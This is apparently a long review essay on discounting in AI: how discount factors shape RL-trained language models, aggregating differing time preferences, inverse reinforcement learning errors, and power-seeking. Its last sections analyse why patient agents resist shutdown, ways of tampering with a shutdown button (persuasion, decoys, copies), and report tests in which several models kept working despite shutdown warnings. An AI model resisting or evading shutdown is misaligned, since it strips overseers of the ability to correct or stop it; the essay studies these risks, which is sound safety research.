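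A fixed penalty per token would also shorten answers. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty is equivalent to discounting in this setting, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that penalties can teach a model to give up early. Suppose an attempt at a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so stopping at once is better. With a discount factor of 0.9998 per token instead, the attempt is worth about 0.08 and stopping is worth nothing, so the attempt is better. The same paper acknowledges that, with discounting, a model may fail to learn the value of a correct answer that lies beyond its effective horizon.

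### Discounting across turns

Agents that use tools work in turns, each of which may involve hundreds of tokens. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks such as changing alarms through simulated apps. Their method reruns a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the model when it passes more of them. They trained with a factor of 0.95 per turn and with no discounting, and did the same for an earlier method, GiGPO. The table gives the share of test tasks that the models completed, averaged over three training runs:

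| Model size | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

At 4B the differences are small enough to be chance, but at the larger sizes discounting lowered accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points. With γ = 0.95, the first turn of a successful attempt gets 63 per cent of the final reward as credit if the attempt takes ten turns, but only 23 per cent if it takes thirty. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the shortest therefore almost always gets the most credit, which Ma and colleagues call a "length tax". Discounted ProCredit produced attempts 9 per cent shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20 per cent shorter at 9B. Most of its drop in accuracy was on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

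Liu and colleagues found a case where discounting helps. Their model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With lower discount factors, it used fewer turns and approached the efficiency of binary search, which halves the range with each guess and, by their calculation, needs about 5.6 turns. Without discounting, a slow solution gets the same reward as a fast one. Most of the extra turns in this game were wasted, whereas many of those in AppWorld were necessary, and a per-turn discount penalises both kinds equally.

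Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) also discount rewards across turns in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, and call the choice of γ crucial. Their method averaged 51.3 per cent accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.8 per cent for GRPO. It also changed the rewards in two other ways, so the gain does not measure the effect of discounting alone. Training allowed at most three turns, so even a discount factor of 0.9 would have reduced the final reward by no more than 19 per cent.

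### What the trained system acquires

In all these methods, γ is a parameter of the training algorithm. The finished model behaves in ways that earned credit under that algorithm, but it need not discount outcomes by γ, or at all. People have to look at the model's choices to find out whether it has a time preference.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how far the two can come apart. They trained agents to be myopic, with γ = 0. Each agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

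| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent that planned ahead would cooperate if its γ were above 0.5. With γ = 0, an agent should always defect, and agents trained by a simple algorithm almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop. They trained a population of agents and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5, so the outer loop tended to copy cooperators. More frequent copying made cooperation more likely.

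Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop used only a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now benefiting from it. The same correlation can distort reward estimates in an algorithm with no outer loop. When the team trained five agents by Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, again with γ = 0, three of them cooperated on about 80 to 90 per cent of steps. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action tends to get 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation can look as good as defection.

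The agents with the outer loop can't have been planning, because their whole policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. They behaved as if they valued future reward, but nothing in them represented the future. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system has a general preference for later rewards or a habit that happened to increase reward in training. Setting γ = 0 in the training code also doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, which is a problem for anyone who relies on short horizons as a safety measure.

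Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. The system's task was to predict which articles users would click on, but its recommendations also changed users' interests. With the outer loop, predictions improved faster and users' interests shifted further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of any sacrifice. This brought cooperation in the dilemma down to nearly the original level in most settings, but it didn't work well in the news service.

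Later experiments with language models are only indirectly relevant to this question. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained with a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. A low factor worked best for the repetition penalty, which should apply to the repeated tokens. But when the researchers lowered the factor for correct answers, the model switched between approaches more often and abandoned those that didn't soon lead to an answer.

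This looks like impatience, and so do the shorter attempts in AppWorld. Both are habits the models show on the kind of task they trained on. We can't infer from them whether the same models would advise a user to take $100 now over $110 next month. A model may also have picked up time preferences from the human text it learned from.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with several discount factors, each tied to its own instruction. "Work as quickly as possible" would be paired with heavy discounting, and "Take as much time as needed" with light discounting. The model's patience would then depend on the instruction as well as its training.

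## Discount rates combined from several people or inferred from behaviour

Even if a model can be instructed to use any level of patience, somebody has to choose that level, and the people it serves may disagree. One compromise is to add everyone's discounted values with equal weight, but the total doesn't behave like a value computed with any single discount factor.

### Averaging two discount factors

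Suppose two people share every reward and enjoy it equally, but one has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. A reward t days away then has an average weight of (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2.

| Delay (days) | Average weight | Implied factor for the next day | Patient person's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 95% |
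| 10 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 99.7% |

The implied factor rises because the impatient person soon gives distant days very little weight, so the average for those days comes almost entirely from the patient person. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) points out that a single decision maker who is unsure which discount function is right faces the same problem. For example, designers who think γ* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 get the weights in the table if they average the two discount functions.

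On Monday, an agent with these weights considers a reward of 11 on Tuesday and a reward of 15 on Wednesday. It values them at 7.7 and 7.95, so it plans to wait. If it gives both people equal weight again on Tuesday, it compares 11 with 15 × 0.70 = 10.5 and takes the 11.

The agent keeps to its plan if it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor every day. On Tuesday the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, or 36 and 64 per cent of the total. The 15 is then worth 15 × 0.757, or about 11.4, so the agent waits.

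The arithmetic is the same as when an agent learns from its own survival. If 0.5 and 0.9 were the daily chances of survival in two equally likely worlds, an agent still running on Tuesday would put a probability of 64 per cent on being in the safer one. That agent has learned something about its world, but an agent that combines two people's preferences learns nothing about those people just because a day has passed. It has to shift the weights deliberately, and somebody has to justify giving the patient person more influence every day.

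### Why no compromise factor works

The agent could avoid the reversal by using one factor in between, such as 0.7. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show what is wrong with this. Suppose someone offers the pair 48 more units today and 100 more in two days, in exchange for 140 fewer tomorrow. At γ = 0.5 the change is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, so both people want it. At γ = 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the compromise agent refuses. (The numbers are new, but the paper's proof uses the same kind of offer.)

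If a group's utility function is time-consistent and never overrules a unanimous preference, it must have the discount factor of one member. If no two members share a discount factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that the others' preferences don't count. Any weighted sum of the utilities of people with different discount factors is present-biased, meaning more impatient about near delays than about distant ones. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on utility t periods away is exactly 1/(1+t), the simplest hyperbolic rule.

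Majority voting doesn't always settle disagreements between people with different discount factors. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which three voters, with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, choose between three streams of rewards, A, B and C. Two voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so whichever stream the group picks, a majority would rather have one of the others.

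They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose payments for others with assigned discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers were present-biased, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by the paper's definition. Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the choosers made each choice once, so the experiment can't show whether people would go back on a plan.

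Millner and Heal also object to the theorem, because its definition of time consistency requires invariance, which means ranking future rewards the same way on every date. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent without a dictator. They prove that a weighted sum of exponential discounters is consistent if and only if each person's weight after τ steps is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor to the power τ. This rule made the agent wait for the 15.

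*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) combines discount rates in another way, for a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. Each person replaces the uncertain date with a fixed date that they find equally good, and the group averages those dates instead of the discounted values. Suppose a reward is equally likely to come today or in ten days. This is as good as a certain reward in 1.0 days for a person with γ = 0.5 and in 3.7 days for a person with γ = 0.9, so the group treats the reward as due in about 2.4 days. The group can then treat near and distant delays alike, but the result covers only single rewards, not streams of them.

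### Pitis's theorem

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) asks whether a reinforcement learning agent that serves several objectives can have a Markovian reward when each objective has its own discount factor. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened before.

In his example, an agent either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

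| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays on the first day and plans to work every day after that. But if it resets the weights each day, the same table applies again, so it always plays, which is the plan it values least.

The theorem rests on four axioms:

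- Each objective, and the combination of them, ranks uncertain prospects by expected value.
- The objectives and their combination are all time-consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of objectives, and each of them can affect the result.

By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the requirements on expected value and indifference force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. Now take two plans that start with the same action and differ only from the next step onwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between them at that step, by each objective's own measure. Seen from the present, the difference in combined value is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. But if the combined agent is consistent and has its own factor γ, the difference must also be γ times the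 combined difference at the next step:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

For two plans that score equally on objective 1, D₁ = 0 and the equation gives γ = γ₂. Likewise, two plans that score equally on objective 2 give γ = γ₁. All three factors must therefore be equal, so no such agent exists if the objectives have different discount factors.

The agent can keep to its plan if its weights depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, as in Millner and Heal's rule. In the example, one day of play lowers the weight on play from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Working every day is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned.

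The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, it can track elapsed time instead, because the weights depend only on how much time has passed. Pitis also allows factors that vary with the state and action, and for these the agent has to keep updating the number for each objective.

### Who decides the distant future

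An agent that carries each person's weight forward stays consistent because the first day's preferences determine all its later choices. If two people start with equal weight and have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient person's share of the weight falls from 50 per cent to about 0.3 per cent after ten days.

Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends most of her half in ten years, while Bertha saves most of hers. A planner who then gave the twins equal weight again, ignoring the past, would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share.

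The argument is weaker when the people change over time. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers oil and must decide in each generation how much to extract. They expect each generation to weigh the views of the people then alive, so they find resetting weights a more realistic description, though they don't claim it is right. Pitis goes further, arguing that people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. A household assistant is closer to the twins example, while a system that serves the public for decades is closer to the oil example.

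Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights are η times the weights carried forward plus 1−η times the current generation's own starting weights. He tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's principals gradually come to value playing about once every ten days.

With η = 1 the agent plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.20 to the first day's planner. With η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, and the value to the first planner is 3.105. With η = 0 it starts with five days of play, and the value falls to 2.635. The slight inconsistency at η = 0.9 therefore lets later preferences count and lowers the value to the first planner by about 3 per cent here. The loss is small because the first planner discounts the distant future to almost nothing.

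### One person with two discount factors

*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) applies the same mathematics to a single person. The person has a long-term reward that fades slowly with delay and a short-term one, such as food or drugs, that fades quickly. They make plans based on the long-term reward but abandon them when the short-term one comes within reach. Armstrong considers three ways an AI could make such a person's goals consistent, and doesn't think any of them is ideal.

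The AI could freeze the person's weights on a given day, which is the same as carrying them forward. If the discount factor is 0.5 for the short-term reward and 0.9 for the long-term reward, the long-term reward's weight grows 357-fold relative to the short-term reward's in ten steps, so the person effectively loses the short-term reward.

If the AI instead gave both rewards the same discount factor, short-term pleasures would count for far more in its long-term plans than they ever did for the person. In Pitis's example, if both factors are 0.9, playing every day is worth 5 and working every day is worth 3, so the agent would never work.

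Armstrong also suggests looking at how the person typically lives and choosing a reward that preserves roughly the same mix. The person would keep their indulgences if they see them as a harmless quirk, but not if they see them as a sin. This approach seems closest to how people think about themselves, but it depends on what counts as typical. The AI must also infer the person's values from their behaviour, and a wrong assumption about discounting can ruin that inference.

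### Mistaking impatience for a different goal

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 gave two reasons for it: to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function that leads to good behaviour.

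Behaviour never determines a unique reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a person might do. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, and two quite different rewards may favour the same actions in the situations observed. The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's choices follow from their rewards. That model normally includes a discount factor.

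Suppose someone can exercise today, with effort they rate at 4, and get a health benefit they rate at 6 in five days. Their discount factor is 0.9 per day, so the benefit is worth only 3.5 to them now and they stay at home. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 concludes that the benefit can't be worth more than about 4.2, since otherwise the person would have exercised.

The observer has mistaken impatience for indifference to health, and the error also affects choices where patience doesn't matter. If an assistant later has to choose between the same health benefit and a treat worth 5, both due on the same day, it will pick the treat, even though the person would have chosen the health benefit.

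### How small an error is safe

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a very small error in the discount factor can lead to a poor estimate of the reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the estimated and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

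A small difference in the discount factor can change which action is best when large positive and negative rewards nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate explain this with an environment in which an agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour. Suppose the direct route gives 1, while the detour gives 990 immediately and −1,000 on the next step. At γ = 0.98 the detour is worth 990 − 980 = 10, so a person with that discount factor takes it. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 990 − 990 = 0, so the direct route is better.

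An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 sees the person take the detour and infers rewards that make the detour better at that factor. An assistant that plans with 0.99 and these inferred rewards will also take the detour, although the person's real rewards favour the direct route at 0.99. The loss of 1 is the whole difference between the two routes, though it is small compared with 990 and 1,000.

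An observer can be wrong about some other parts of the model without losing the guarantee. In one standard model, people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so, and a "temperature" sets how random their choices are. Skalse and Abate show that an error in the temperature doesn't remove the guarantee. Errors in the discount factor, which do remove it, are hard to avoid because published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely.

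This is a worst-case result, and real rewards may rarely cancel so exactly. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions, for example to simple ones, might restore some guarantees. But it is not easy to ensure that the restriction excludes the troublesome pairs without also excluding the true reward.

### Learning the discount factor as well

If observers don't know a person's discount factor, they can try to infer it along with the reward. This is easier with several people who want the same thing and differ only in patience. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, under the standard model of noisy choice, behaviour under two different discount factors determines the shared reward up to a constant, but only if the observer knows both factors.

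*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. One of its examples is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function explains the behaviour, or one does but may be wrong. In a small simulated task with two experts, the researchers found a reward function that fitted the behaviour perfectly for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of these reward functions led to large errors on new tasks, so a perfect fit was weak evidence that a reward function was correct.

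Adding a third expert solved the problem in all three simulated tasks, leaving only the true discount factors as a fit. Each extra expert adds one unknown per state but one equation per state-action pair, so wrong factors soon lead to contradictions. This is encouraging, but it depends on precise knowledge of the experts' behaviour and on the assumption that they all share one goal, whereas real doctors may disagree about what matters.

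Another approach is to measure patience where the rewards are already known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* estimates a discount function from the moments when a person switches from one action to another, because the two actions must then be equally good. For example, someone who is just willing to give up $10 today for $15 in five days has a discount factor of about 0.92 per day. An observer could then use that factor to infer what the person wants in other situations, if the person discounts other rewards, such as health, the same way as money.

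### People who don't discount exponentially

Most of these results assume that people discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what an observer can learn from people who don't. They model naive, sophisticated and resolute people. Resolute people follow the plan they made at the start even after their preferences change. In the paper's gym example, a resolute person buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one never buys it.

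Even with unlimited data and a correct discount function, naive or sophisticated behaviour with some randomness reveals only how much better one action is than another in each state, according to the person's own discounting. Two sets of rewards show how much this can leave undetermined. The top row is Skalse and Abate's example, and the other is an added illustration. Both people are naive and weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

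| What the person wants | Rewards for buying, exercising and the later benefit | Value of buying | Value of exercising, once at the gym | The same at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be fit | −1, −16 and 30 | 1 | −1 | 11 |
| To own a membership | 1, −1 and 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Two people usually buy a gym membership and then go home without exercising, and they do so equally often. One wants to be fit but keeps failing to exercise, while the other likes having a membership and dislikes exercise. A patient assistant with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell them apart because they behave the same way.

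Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in a person but a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The only exception they allow is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away.

The observer can still learn more by changing the situation. If the gym made the visit compulsory, the person who wants to be fit would value the membership at 1 and the other person at 0.5. An assistant that can ask questions or offer new choices therefore has an advantage over one that only watches. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer also assumes the wrong discount function, for example by treating a hyperbolic discounter as exponential.

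### Plans or later choices?

Suppose an AI assistant knows that its user wants to be fit. On Sunday the user asks it to book an exercise class for Tuesday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to cancel. Even if the assistant knew the user's rewards and discount function perfectly, that wouldn't be enough to determine which request it should follow.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues for freezing the weights because an agent best serves its current goals if the agents it designs share them, which is much the same reasoning as Omohundro's. This explains why Sunday's user would want the assistant to hold them to the plan. But Tuesday's user could make the same argument for Tuesday's weights, so it doesn't determine which day's weights the assistant should freeze.

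Sometimes a person's earlier and later selves agree more than their choices suggest. In the example of work and play, a person who decides afresh each day always plays, yet every day they would value permanent work at 3.00 and permanent play at 1.00. An assistant that helped them keep to a rule of working would leave them better off by their own valuation on each day. The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday is harder because Tuesday's self does value the 16 more, so the assistant has to side with one self against another.

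The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests a standard for such cases by focusing on people whose series of choices serves their large, lasting concerns badly. If the user still cares about fitness on Tuesday, that concern counts in favour of the class. If they have changed so much that they no longer care about it, they have no lasting concern to be held to.

The assistant could test this by asking on Tuesday about a class next week. If the user cancels today's class but still wants next week's, they are probably reacting to how close the effort is. If they want neither, they may have learned something or changed their mind, and an assistant that enforced Sunday's plan would then be pursuing a goal the user no longer has.

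The user could also tell the assistant on Sunday to refuse a cancellation on Tuesday. This gives the assistant clearer authority to hold them to the plan, but only sophisticated users would think to ask for it. Naive users, who need the help just as much, expect to go to the class without it.

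## Patience, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

An assistant that refuses to cancel an exercise class does little harm if its user can switch it off. But an agent may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it earns no reward afterwards. A higher discount factor γ strengthens that reason by giving more weight to the future rewards the agent would lose.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

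Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a reward for every state. To measure the power of a state, they draw goals at random, work out the best discounted value V that an agent with each goal could get from that state, and average the results. They leave out the reward R for the state itself, which the agent can't change, and rescale the total so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

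power = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of (V − R)

The result is the average reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step onwards, with nearer steps counting for more.

As an illustration, suppose an agent in a building has three options:

- Off: the agent shuts down and stays in that state for ever.
- Corridor: on the next step the agent enters one of three rooms, where it stays for ever.
- Hall: on the next step the agent visits one of five stalls, and after that it must go out to a yard, where it stays for ever.

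If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. Neither figure depends on γ, but γ does affect the share of goals for which the corridor is better than the off state, because the agent must spend a step in the corridor before reaching a room. At γ = 0 only the reward for that step counts, so the share is one half. As γ rises, the choice of rooms matters more, and the share is 0.5 + 0.25γ.

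| γ | Power of the corridor | Power of the hall | Goals that favour the corridor over shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 74.8% |

With 99 rooms instead of three, about 98.5 per cent of goals would favour the corridor at γ = 0.99.

The hall offers more choice than the corridor, but only for one step. The hall therefore has more power when γ is below 0.25 and less when γ is above it. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves more generally that when γ = 0, if each action has only one possible outcome and rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the action that gains the most power leads to the state with the most immediate successors.

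At γ = 1, Turner proves that an agent that can stay where it is can't expect to gain power by moving. Delay doesn't reduce an option's value to a perfectly patient agent, so its power already includes every option it can eventually reach. It can lose power only by doing something it can't undo. For γ below 1, Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1−γ. Reversible moves therefore hardly affect a patient agent's power, while an irreversible one such as shutdown can reduce it a lot.

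More power isn't always better for a particular goal. In one of Turner's examples, with γ = 0.12, the best route goes through the state with less power for about 91 per cent of randomly drawn goals.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems don't require goals to be uniformly random. Turner and colleagues start from any goal and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the agent in the building cares only about its long-run average reward, and its goal gives the off state the highest reward. Swapping that reward with any room's gives a new goal under which that room is best. With three rooms, there are three such swaps. If all the rewards differ, staying on is best under three quarters of the possible assignments.

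With γ below 1, swapping the rewards of the off state and the best room may not change the agent's choice. Suppose the reward per step is 0 in the corridor, 1 in the off state and 0.9 in the best room. After the swap, the agent can shut down and get 0.9 per step immediately, or wait one step in the corridor and then get 1 per step in the room. It stays on only if γ is above 0.9.

Turner and colleagues also prove theorems that hold for every γ, but these require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one that matches it step by step. Their results for γ = 1 require only a match between the places where the agent can end up, so they apply much more widely. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it best in the long run to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single final state while survival leaves thousands of possibilities. The comparisons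 of power for γ = 1 also hold for factors close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues leave open whether the results about optimal behaviour do too.

All these theorems concern agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally but don't prove it. Their most worrying claim, that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is also only a conjecture.

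### Whether the theorems predict trained systems

An agent acts on the goal it has, so the number of rearrangements of that goal that would favour an action doesn't determine how likely the agent is to take it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street, or can rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values would favour some crime, but having more crimes to choose from hardly makes them more likely to commit one, because training and upbringing don't assign values to outcomes at random.

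Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how a modeller divides up the world. In one example, designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine connected states and the building still has three rooms, Dreamland is the better long-run choice for three quarters of goals. If agents behaved like this, designers could make them harmless by offering them a large enough Dreamland. But counting states is a poor way to predict an agent's behaviour if a sensible agent would treat all nine states as much the same.

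This is a good objection to reading the shares of goals as probabilities. But an agent that earns reward only while running still has a reason to stay on, however we count the states.

An agent that avoids shutdown won't necessarily take power from people. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent could have a lot of power, as defined in the theorems, and use it to save whales.

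Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to make the theorems more applicable to trained agents. They assume that training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has met but leaves its rewards for new states open, with every assignment equally likely. The swapping argument then applies to the new states, provided γ is high enough. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that this ignores how trained systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one.

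Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original idea without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. His agents choose between branches of a decision tree and assign some utility to each final outcome. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting too, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goal. The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, since an option that lets it reach almost any outcome suits almost every goal.

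In Tarsney's model, patience is part of the utility function. An agent that cares only about the next hour gives equal utility to outcomes that differ only after that hour, so it gains nothing from extra power over what happens later.

### What a patient agent will pay to stay on

Suppose an agent earns u per step while it is running and nothing after shutdown. It can pay a one-time cost c now to prevent a shutdown that would otherwise happen on the next step. Staying on for ever is worth γu + γ²u + γ³u + …, or γu/(1−γ), so the agent pays if:

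c < γu/(1−γ), or equivalently γ > c/(c+u)

For c = 50 and u = 1, the threshold is about 0.980. An agent with γ = 0.97 accepts the shutdown, while one with γ = 0.99 acts to prevent it, even though both agents have the same goal.

| γ | Most it would pay if shutdown is due on the next step | Most it would pay if shutdown is due in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0003 |
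| 0.99 | 99 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 905 |

The most an agent would give up to reduce the chance of shutdown is proportional to the size of the reduction. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 9.9u to lower the chance of shutdown on the next step from 50 to 40 per cent, if it faced no later threat.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a more general result that doesn't assume exponential discounting. He assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are transitive, and that they don't depend on which other options are available. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if it achieves its goals equally well at each step and shutdown comes at the same time in both.

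His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts on the second step to finding 50 on the first. Suppose the agent is due to shut down on the second step. It considers finding 50 facts and then shutting down as good as finding 50, running for another step without finding any, and then shutting down. It considers both worse than finding none on the first step and 101 on the second. The agent would therefore give up 50 facts now to keep running for one more step.

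An exponential discounter makes this sacrifice if γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and at γ = 0.99 as many as 99. More generally, Thornley's theorem shows that more patient agents, meaning those that accept a given loss now for a smaller later gain, will sacrifice more to influence their shutdown.

By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down than continue would give something up to make people press the button. This matters for Thorstad's reply to another of Thornley's theorems. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the request convinces an agent that cares about people that running on has a 10 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm per step and a 90 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good. Running on is then worth −1.1 per step, so the agent wants to stop, and the more patient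 it is, the more it will give up to do so. Patience can therefore make an agent with good aims more willing to comply, even though it makes one with bad aims harder to stop.

Designers could also train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. The aversion might cover only the methods of tampering that came up in training, and not others such as persuasion, decoy buttons or copies of the agent. It might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Patience makes such gains more common. In the example with u = 1, an aversion equivalent to a penalty of 50 would restrain an agent with γ = 0.98 but not one with γ = 0.99.

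### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad reviews experiments on whether existing models resist shutdown. In the most thorough one, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

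An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling the models that this instruction took priority over every other one reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the findings as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. He also notes that the task involved no serious harm.

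These tests don't measure patience, because the shutdown interrupted a task that the models had been told to finish. A model could resist the shutdown without caring about anything after the last problem. Even an agent with a short horizon has a reason to resist a shutdown that comes before that horizon ends.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

If patience gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, designers could make it impatient on purpose. Thornley suggests training agents with rewards that shrink with delay and calls the approach promising. But less patient agents are generally less useful, and even a minimally patient one will sometimes accept some loss to influence its shutdown button. He thinks the approach depends on whether people can ensure that the agent would actually lose more by tampering with the button than it is willing to give up.

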